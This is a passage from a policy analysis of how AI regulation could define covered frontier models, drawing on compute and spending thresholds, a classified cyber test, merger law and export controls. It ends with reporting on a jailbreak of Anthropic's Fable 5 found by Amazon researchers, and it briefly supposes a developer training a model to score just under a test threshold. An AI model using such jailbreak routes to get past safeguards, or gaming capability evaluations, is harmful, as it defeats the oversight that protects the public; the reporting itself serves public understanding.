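The spending test goes wrong for two hypothetical developers. The first is a laboratory that spends $40 million distilling a strong model and training the distilled model further on biology, until the model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The laboratory's spending is far below $1 billion, so it has no obligations under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. They argue that the largest firms would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but say they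 "do not have any very good answer" for everyone else. They suggest investing heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack, and perhaps a separate rule for firms behind the frontier if there are few enough of them.

The second developer spends $2 billion a year on a general-purpose model that turns out mediocre and harmless, but the law still covers it. (The sample definition would exclude a developer that spent the money on weather forecasting, because that aim is too narrow.) This mistake is much less serious if the law requires only regular reports, which a company of that size can afford and which would help the regulator learn that the model is harmless. The mistake would be expensive if every covered company needed permission to release a model. A spending trigger therefore suits light duties better than heavy ones.

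### Testing the ability itself

The US government took the most direct approach on June 2, 2026, when President Trump ordered several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (*Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

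Under the order, developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Press reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, which may come later. The government and the developer choose the partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. As in the EU's notification rule, capability determines which models are covered, and the developer's plans determine the timing.

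A cyber benchmark avoids much of the trouble with compute. Testers would identify a small reasoning model that can break into networks and exclude a huge one that cannot, without needing to know how many training runs had failed. But Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned a year earlier against making a law's application depend on dangerous abilities. Experts disagree about what those abilities are and how to measure them, and developers have a reason not to look for them if finding one would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan left room for a cautious rule about models that clearly show a highly dangerous ability. Hacking may now meet that condition, given the results Anthropic announced for Claude Mythos Preview two months before the order. Abilities in other fields may not meet it yet, and the order's benchmark doesn't cover them.

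### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around August 1 and went through it with leading AI companies at the White House on August 4, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings, a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework excludes open models, whatever they can do, and does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

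This makes the test less purely about ability than the order suggested. The three tests would treat four imaginary models as follows:

| Model | Compute above 10^26 FLOP | Developer spending above $1 billion a year | Cyber test, as Axios describes the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab's distilled model that can help make a pathogen | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered: wrong kind of danger |
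| Large company's mediocre general-purpose model | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Leading developer's small reasoning model, very good at hacking | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably covered, if the developer submits it |
| Start-up's open-weight model, very good at hacking | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered: open model |

None of the three tests covers the first and last models, which are arguably the two most worrying. The European Commission could still cover them if their developers offered them in the EU, because it can designate models below its compute threshold. Nolan notes that Washington's exclusion of open models seems to leave out the Chinese releases that most worry the government.

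Reviewed models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and their developers' employees would have limited access. That would restrict internal use, which state laws address only weakly. But officials also asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, when a developer's staff may already have been working with the model for months.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concerns that the secrecy may keep companies out of the voluntary scheme, because those that officials did not brief know too little about it. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. A developer can do this under a compute threshold, but under this framework it would have to ask, since officials share the classified threshold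 only "as appropriate".

Outsiders can't check the government's judgement either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The public also has less evidence about capabilities. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit, to stop publishing its reviews while agencies carried out the order.

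Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on September 1. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", although The Next Web had reported in August that the framework itself was not classified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the government had refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

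A commentator in Semafor suspects that the government doesn't yet have much of a method to disclose. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, went further in June, saying that the administration itself did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos. If that was still true in August, the trigger in practice was official concern, and the test existed mainly on paper.

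### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics soon argued that the government had created one anyway. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. Two weeks later OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request and after sharing the partners' names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the green light for a public release. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* dates that release to July 9, weeks before the framework was complete.

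Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though he concedes that no single one does. OpenAI agreed to a request, but the government had just taken a competitor's models away from the public. The Foundation for American Innovation, which has different politics, reached much the same conclusion.

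The case is weaker on paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing, and warns that dangerous models could go unreviewed if developers decline to take part. De Mooy says that the government lacks statutory authority to make companies hand over their models under the order. Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) faults Trump for not making the scheme mandatory.

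GPT-5.6 is good evidence for Conner's view, since OpenAI had a product ready, waited at the government's request and launched when officials agreed. It is harder to establish whether that became routine. The withheld records include 28 messages to AI companies about partners cleared to use a covered model before release. They run from June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to September 17, so the government kept clearing early users well after that model was public. The government's descriptions of the messages don't show whether a company could have refused. The clearest test would be what happened to a developer that declined review and released a covered model anyway.

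The arrangement may offer developers less protection than a licence, since an applicant for a licence normally knows the criteria and can appeal. De Mooy points out that the order leaves open when the 30 days start, whether officials can extend them and what happens when they run out. She proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government cites a legal power to stop the release and gives its reasons.

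### Definitions that update

Several proposals from 2026 try to keep a capability test accurate as models improve. Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI to consult companies in writing a definition based on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and to revise it regularly. The EU's AI Act partly does this, with an adjustable compute threshold and a definition of high-impact capabilities that refers to the most advanced models.

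Comparing models with the leaders keeps the number of regulated models small, but as with Toner and Fist's preferred meaning of "frontier", older models drop out while remaining just as dangerous. A definition based on specific abilities would avoid this, provided that the people revising it don't remove a dangerous ability merely because many models now have it. The definition would then cover more and more models, which is Maldonado's criticism of the compute threshold, but each of those models would actually have a dangerous ability.

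Whoever can update a definition can also abuse that power to help one company or hurt another. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, because they take no money from developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

De Mooy would keep the detailed tests classified but publish the threshold that triggers a review, as the government has long done with export controls on encryption. Companies could look up the key length, in bits, at which the rules applied, while officials kept their methods for assessing products secret. This precedent shows that tests can stay secret when the threshold is public. But hacking ability has no unit comparable to key length, which anyone can check. A published threshold would have to refer to scores on particular tests, and a developer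 that knew the tests could train a model to score just below it.

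## Merger law: when a firm that could enter a market counts as a competitor

Competition authorities try to predict whether a firm would have entered a market by looking at its money, skills, incentives and plans. They have no equivalent of a compute threshold.

The main US law against anticompetitive mergers is section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914), which bans mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court held that section 7 requires a probable loss of competition. The loss need not be certain, but a remote possibility is not enough. If the two biggest bakeries in a town merge, the loss of competition is obvious. The loss is harder to judge if the buyer sells nothing in that town but could start to, because it has spare ovens in the next one.

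Courts have two doctrines for mergers between a firm in a market and an outsider that could enter it. Actual potential competition applies when the outsider would have entered on its own, so the merger deprives customers of a future competitor. Perceived potential competition applies when firms already in the market compete harder because they fear the outsider might enter, and the merger removes that fear.

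| | Actual potential competition | Perceived potential competition |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Concentrated in few hands | The same |
| Means | A feasible way to enter without buying the target | The visible characteristics and abilities of a likely entrant |
| Incentive | Good reasons to enter independently | Good reasons to enter, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Effect | Entry would probably loosen the market's concentration or help customers in another way | The firms in the market did in fact compete harder |
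| Whose thinking matters | The outsider's, if other evidence is unclear | That of the firms already in the market |

The doctrine of perceived potential competition is the closest merger law comes to a rule based only on what a firm could do. A company that has privately decided not to enter a market can still keep prices down there, as long as the firms already in it don't know about that decision.

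### Brewers, banks, outboard motors and sterilisers

The Supreme Court developed the doctrines in two cases from the 1970s. In *Falstaff* (1973), a brewer that sold no beer in New England wanted to buy Narragansett, the region's leading seller. Falstaff's managers testified that they would never have entered without buying an existing brewer, and the trial judge believed them. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the judge had not considered whether the possibility of Falstaff entering already influenced the brewers in New England. Justice Marshall, in a separate opinion, warned judges not to rely on managers' statements when objective evidence strongly suggests that a firm could enter.

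*Marine Bancorporation* (1974) concerned a Seattle bank's plan to buy a bank in Spokane, at the other end of Washington State. The Seattle bank had plenty of money, but state law limited its ability to open branches there. The Court rejected the government's case and set out the conditions for actual potential competition that judges still use. As in *Falstaff*, it left open whether the doctrine is valid, but lower courts have applied it anyway.

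The government did better in *Yamaha* (1981). Yamaha had formed a joint venture with Brunswick, an American manufacturer of outboard motors. The appeals court concluded that Yamaha would probably have entered the American market alone, since it already made and sold the motors in other countries. In *Steris* (2015), the target, a British company called Synergy, had made real plans to build X-ray sterilisation plants in the United States but cancelled them while the merger was pending. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, blamed the merger for the cancellation. The judge accepted that Synergy had business reasons, including customers who would not commit to the new method, and allowed the deal.

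Courts have also disagreed about how likely entry must be. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2023), Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared their standards before choosing his own.

| Decision | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| *Atlantic Richfield* (Fourth Circuit, 1977) | "Strict proof" |
| *Mercantile Texas* (Fifth Circuit, 1981) | A "reasonable probability", meaning appreciably more than 50% |
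| *Yamaha* (Eighth Circuit, 1981) | The firm would probably have entered |
| *Tenneco* (Second Circuit, 1982) | The firm would likely have entered in the near future |
| *B.A.T. Industries* (the FTC itself, 1984) | "Clear proof" |
| *Meta* (2023) | A reasonable probability, noticeably above 50% |

Oddly, the FTC had held itself to a stricter standard than several courts required. By 2023 it was arguing for an easier one.

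### Meta and the fitness app

In October 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and makes virtual-reality (VR) headsets, agreed to buy Within, the small company behind the VR workout app Supernatural. The FTC sued in July 2022. It argued that Meta would otherwise have built its own fitness app, and that Within already felt pressure from that possibility.

Judge Davila agreed with the FTC that the market to examine was VR apps designed for exercise, separate from gyms, exercise bikes and VR games. Supernatural had 82.4% of that market's revenue. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Here the index was 6,917, of which Supernatural contributed about 6,790. Official guidelines at the time treated anything above 2,500 as highly concentrated. Other measures gave lower figures, such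 as 2,098 when counting monthly users across all the fitness apps in Meta's store. The judge was inclined to treat the market as concentrated but did not have to decide, because the FTC lost on other grounds.

Meta had some of the means to build its own VR fitness app. It had spent more than $12.4 billion on VR in its latest financial year and employed many expert VR engineers. But an app like Supernatural also needs trainers, new workouts every day, music rights and a studio that can film in three dimensions, and Meta had none of these. The FTC replied that Meta could hire people or find a partner, as another VR company had done. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that the gaps were not insurmountable but still counted them against the FTC. Meta's wealth proved little, since making a successful VR app doesn't take a large team or much money.

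The evidence that Meta had an incentive to build its own fitness app was also mixed. Meta was enthusiastic about VR fitness because it attracted women and older people, who bought fewer headsets, and kept them coming back. But Meta would sell those headsets whoever made the app, whereas the electric saw manufacturer in an earlier case would earn nothing from petrol chainsaws until it started making them. Meta could benefit from the fitness market by giving other developers money and technical help, as it already did. Its best reason to build an app was that this would help it design fitness hardware, though it had already produced some without an app of its own.

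### What Meta had planned

Judge Davila had set a rule for combining this evidence with evidence about Meta's intentions. He would start with objective evidence of means and incentive. If that was weak, inconclusive or conflicting, he would use subjective evidence to resolve the doubt, but subjective evidence could not overcome objective evidence that directly contradicted it. He also gave little weight to what Meta's employees said during the lawsuit, when they had an obvious reason to deny any plan to enter, and relied mainly on documents they had written before it.

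Those documents weakened the FTC's case. In March 2021, staff prepared five options for Meta's head of VR technology: buy Within, buy another company, turn Meta's popular rhythm game Beat Saber into a fitness app, give more money to outside developers, or do nothing. Staff did not list building a new app as an option, and warned that it would be hard. Meta's record also weakened the case, since it had bought at least nine VR studios in three years and mostly built its own apps only when users would supply the content.

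The remaining option was a fitness version of Beat Saber. A Meta director had the idea of working with Peloton, the exercise-bike company. A consultant offered to study the idea for $23,500, but the director never accepted, and the proposal does not appear in the record for more than two months afterwards. Another executive called such a game a "perpetual white whale". When talks with Within stalled in September, a vice-president suggested reviving the idea, but the judge discounted the remark because the vice-president had been in the job for six weeks and knew little about VR fitness.

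The FTC also argued that a company with Meta's resources and enthusiasm would have found some way to enter the market. Judge Davila called this impermissibly speculative. Section 7 required a feasible route and a reasonable estimate of when the company would take it, so he considered only the routes that Meta had studied. He also ruled out entry by buying a smaller app and building it up, because the FTC had not argued that Meta could have done this.

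The claim about perceived competition failed for lack of recent evidence. Within's founders had worried about Beat Saber before they launched Supernatural in April 2020, but by September one of them had written that the concern "quickly went away once people started using us". The FTC also had to show that fear of Meta had changed how firms in the market behaved, but an internal email about expecting more competition did not mention Meta.

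Judge Davila said that a company's plans need not matter in every case, and he worried that requiring evidence of them would reward firms for rushing into mergers without exploring alternatives. But once he found the objective evidence inconclusive, he used Meta's plans to decide which means of entry to consider. The FTC had first argued that Meta could enter the market, and it lost largely because Meta had shown so little intent to do so.

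### How likely, and how harmful

Ten months later the FTC and the Justice Department issued new merger guidelines that would have helped the FTC on nearly every disputed point. Under *Guideline 4*, officials consider a firm's overall ability to enter, including what it could gain through a partner other than the target. If the firm considered entering on its own, they generally take that as a sign that it would have. For perceived competition, they need only show that firms in the market could reasonably have seen the outsider as a potential entrant and that it was likely to influence them. Objective evidence can be enough for both.

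Under these terms, the Beat Saber proposal would have supported the FTC's case, although its vagueness might still have been a problem. The guidelines explain how the agencies decide which mergers to challenge, but judges are free to disagree with them.

After the change of government, the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, kept the merger guidelines in February 2025, warning that guidelines that changed with every administration would become largely worthless to businesses and courts. In January 2026 a lawyer at the agency said it was using them to assess AI mergers (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*).

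Guideline 4 also contains a sliding scale: the more concentrated the market, the less likely entry has to be for the agencies to be concerned, because customers in such a market lose more when a possible rival disappears. Gilbert and Melamed (2024), in *Potential Competition and the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, argue more generally for considering the size of the harm as well as its probability. Suppose one outsider has a 60% chance of entering a market and would save customers $10 million a year, while another has a 20% chance and would save them $200 million. The expected savings are $6 million and $40 million a year, but a court that requires the probability of entry to exceed 50% would protect only the $6 million.

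The objection is that a regulator could justify almost any intervention by imagining a large enough harm. Estimates of a new entrant's effect can be as speculative as estimates of whether it will enter, and multiplying the two makes neither more reliable. Mergers can also have benefits, such as giving a start-up the money to finish its product.

The best-known numbers on the harm come from *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021), which studied what happened to experimental drugs after a larger company bought their developers. Buyers were less likely to continue a project if it overlapped with a drug they already sold, especially if the buyer faced little competition. By the study's conservative estimate, between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions were made to eliminate a future competitor. These deals were disproportionately common just below the size at which companies have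 to notify the competition authorities.

That is enough to justify scrutiny, but a ban on all such purchases would mostly stop deals made for other reasons. The method also reveals a motive only across many acquisitions, by comparing projects that overlapped with projects that did not. It cannot establish why a particular company closed a particular project. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so regulators have no comparable sample from which to infer intentions.

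### Rivals with nothing yet to sell

Judges can sometimes avoid predicting entry by treating development itself as competition. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, although neither company's competing product was yet on sale in the United States (*Federal Trade Commission v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp*, 2026). Both were developing a heart valve that doctors could insert through a blood vessel to treat a condition affecting more than 100,000 Americans. Edwards had acquired its valve in July 2024 by buying a start-up, JC Medical, and JenaValve was the only other company with such a valve in American clinical trials. The companies dropped the deal soon after the ruling (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

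Edwards did not expect approval for its valve before 2029. But the court found that the two companies were already competing to improve their valves and bring them to market quickly, and that the merger would end this rivalry. According to *4 Lessons From FTC's Successful Bid To Block Edwards Deal* (Hochstadt, Falls and Chan, 2026), a potential-competition theory would have required the FTC to show that both products would probably reach the market. That can be hard to show. If each valve independently had a 60% chance of reaching the market, the chance that both would was only 36%.

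The court was also more forgiving than Judge Davila about missing capability. JenaValve was short of money and factory capacity, and regulators had found deficiencies in its application. The court said JenaValve could raise more money or find a different buyer, whereas Judge Davila had treated similar suggestions about Meta as speculation. The cases involved different legal theories, but the companies' conduct may also help explain the contrast. JenaValve had already taken its valve through a large American trial, while Meta had not paid for a $23,500 study.

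The progress of a company developing a high-risk medical device is unusually easy to follow. The company needs permission to test the device on people, usually runs a small study and then a large one, and finally applies for approval. The process takes eight and a half years on average. Two AI developers racing to train their next models are competing in much the same sense, but they don't go through a similar series of public stages.

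### Instagram, WhatsApp and an AI chip deal

In its other case against Meta, the FTC sued in 2020 over the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, arguing that Meta had kept an illegal monopoly by buying its most threatening young rivals. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. According to *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals* (Rosner and Jacobson, 2025), the FTC had failed to prove that "personal social networking" was a separate market from social media in general, or that Meta currently had monopoly power. *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes the judge's description of a market with apps "surging and receding".

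The ruling therefore did not settle whether Instagram would have become a strong independent competitor, or whether a dominant company may buy a young rival to remove the threat. The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026. It argues that the judge should have assessed whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case went to trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). The case was still pending in late August, when the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, urged the appeals court to uphold the decision (*WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta*, 2026). The FTC had let the Instagram purchase go ahead in 2012. By the time of the trial, it had much better evidence of what Instagram could become, but the market had also changed greatly.

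Nvidia's deal with Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips, has raised related concerns. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire many of its key employees, including its chief executive. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that the deal appeared designed to evade competition authorities. In September 2026 The Next Web reported that the Justice Department was investigating the deal (*The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). The senators called Groq an existing competitor, so their complaint does not depend on either potential-competition doctrine. But such deals can also stop an emerging rival from becoming a serious one, much as a killer acquisition does, according to an article in ProMarket.

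AI regulators could face the same difficulty. A frontier developer might license a start-up's research methods and hire most of its researchers without buying the company. A rule that depended on a change of ownership might not cover this transfer of capability.

### How far the comparison goes for AI

AI regulators could most usefully borrow merger law's practice of asking separately about a firm's means, incentive and timing. If a cloud-computing company had 100,000 advanced chips and a strong engineering team but no experience of training frontier models, a regulator following Judge Davila's approach would check whether the company had the specific resources it needed, such as suitable data and people who know how to manage a very large training run. The regulator would then ask whether the company needed its own model or already earned enough by renting chips to developers. Finally, it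 would estimate roughly when the company could be ready. These questions would probably rule out many rich technology companies as potential frontier developers.

His standard of proof would work badly for AI regulation. A 10% chance that a company will soon build a model that could help someone cause mass casualties is well below 50%, but a regulator would be foolish to ignore it. Gilbert and Melamed's reasoning fits that case better, as long as the rule's burden is proportionate. A 10% chance might justify a requirement to report training plans, but it would be a weak basis for a ban.

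Under Guideline 4, the agencies require different likelihoods of entry for different purposes. They may object to a merger that would remove a potential entrant, even if that firm's entry is too uncertain to excuse a merger between two existing competitors. An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer for information because it might soon have a dangerous capability, while refusing to treat the possibility that an untried safeguard would contain that capability as sufficient reassurance. Both approaches are cautious because they require more evidence for reassurance than for concern.

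The comparison with merger law is limited because the regulators may have different goals. Competition authorities usually welcome entry, so they protect a firm that might enter a market by stopping an existing competitor from buying it, or by stopping it from buying an existing competitor instead of entering on its own. If an AI regulator is worried about dangerous models, another company able to build one adds to the risk. Perceived potential competition is valuable in merger law because firms that fear a new rival may cut their prices, but the same pressure could be harmful in AI, where a developer that fears a competitor's next model may cut its safety tests.

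A merger also gives officials a definite event to examine. The companies usually have to report a large deal in advance, and the authorities can demand documents and ask a court to block the deal before it closes. In *Edwards*, the two sides reviewed thousands of documents and questioned dozens of witnesses within two months. A developer's capability, however, may grow through many small purchases, hires and discoveries, none of which it has to report as a merger. The EU's notification rule gives regulators a similar event to examine, but mainly for training runs that will pass its compute threshold. Regulators would need other grounds to demand evidence of intent from a developer with no such run planned.

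## Export controls: lists of items and rules about end use

A machine tool that shapes car parts can also shape missile parts, and the seller's government has little control over how the tool is used once it is abroad. The United States restricts exports of such dual-use items in two ways. It restricts some items because of what they can do, whoever the buyer is, and almost any other item if the buyer has a forbidden purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs both systems under the Export Administration Regulations, which get their legal authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

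List-based controls are capability rules. Each entry on the Commerce Control List describes an item by its technical properties, such as the precision of a machine tool or the speed of a chip. To work out whether it needs a licence, the exporter compares its product with the entry and checks the destination. The licence may be easier to get if the buyer is trustworthy, but the exporter still needs one.

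End-use and end-user controls depend on intent, and they can cover an item that is not on the list. An ordinary laptop needs a licence if the exporter knows that a foreign missile programme will use it. Some of these rules also restrict what Americans may do to support nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work, as BIS explains in its overview.

### What an exporter knows or is told

A rule that depends on what exporters know could reward them for not asking questions. To prevent this, BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness when an exporter consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. The standard has been in the regulations since 1996, and a post on the law blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement sums it up as "What did you really think was happening?" BIS's guidance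 for exporters gives the example of a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. If a dealer fills the order and avoids finding out why the bakery wants them, officials may treat the dealer as having known the reason.

BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it needs a licence for certain exports, whatever the company believed before. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not publish it or invite comments beforehand. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* describes such letters as a fairly regular tool against sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. BIS often follows them with broader, public restrictions.

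Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague on a temporary work visa, the law treats the design as having been exported to India. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose.

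### Chips built to fit under the limit

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing speed. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so selling it to China required a licence.

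Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The rule's weakness was clearer with the H800, a version of the faster H100. The H800's processing score was about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it needed no licence because its link was also too slow to meet the other condition.

In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from the test and relied on the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip is covered if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have split one large chip into several small ones, each under the limit, and joined them inside a computer. A lower tier, with lighter procedures for some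 sales, covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
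| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the new test. Its TPP was 32 points below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was just under the limit of 3.2. But it could move data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which matters a great deal when running a finished model and which the test did not measure. Because the chip had passed the capability test, officials turned to its possible end use. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That summer officials agreed to license sales.

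The thresholds determine which exports need a licence, and BIS decides whether to grant one under a separate policy. In January 2026 it relaxed that policy for China. Officials would judge applications on their merits, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, subject to conditions on testing, volume and the buyer's own customers. Nvidia's H200 is within those limits, so it can be eligible for sale to China even though its TPP, which is about the same as the H100's, is more than three times the control threshold.

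Even the chip list depends on purpose in one case. It exempts chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, mainly to avoid restricting gaming hardware.

The chip limits were not a complete failure, even though Nvidia designed around them. They were partly meant to make Nvidia sell weaker chips, and the H20 was much weaker for training than the H100. The H800 is a better example of failure, since Nvidia had reduced only the property it could most easily give up. In both cases, Nvidia could read the rule, measure its chip and know before shipping whether it needed a licence, an opportunity Anthropic did not have in June 2026.

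### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the filtered public version of its newest model, and Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat.

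At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. His main demand was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

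The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that a control on employees' access could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever was worrying the government.

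### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, gave the government's side on social media the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and the government had then acted "reluctantly". Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a senior official about the company's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

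Anthropic disputed that there was much to fix. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and repair its flaws. It said the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

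Anthropic later published more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case in Amazon's report, Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

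Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result is specific, and outsiders with access to Amazon's report could repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. The government has not published its own technical account. It could best reply that Anthropic tested only what this jailbreak had produced, and that a small gap in the safeguards might have led to a larger one. Those safeguards restricted a model that Anthropic itself considered better at hacking than all but the most skilled people.

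Press reports offered another explanation. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Other reports said a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

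### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for more than 100 listed American companies and agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. In his letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The public version, which had filters, stayed offline for four more days while the selected organisations were using the more dangerous product again.

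Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to tell officials about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing unit, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

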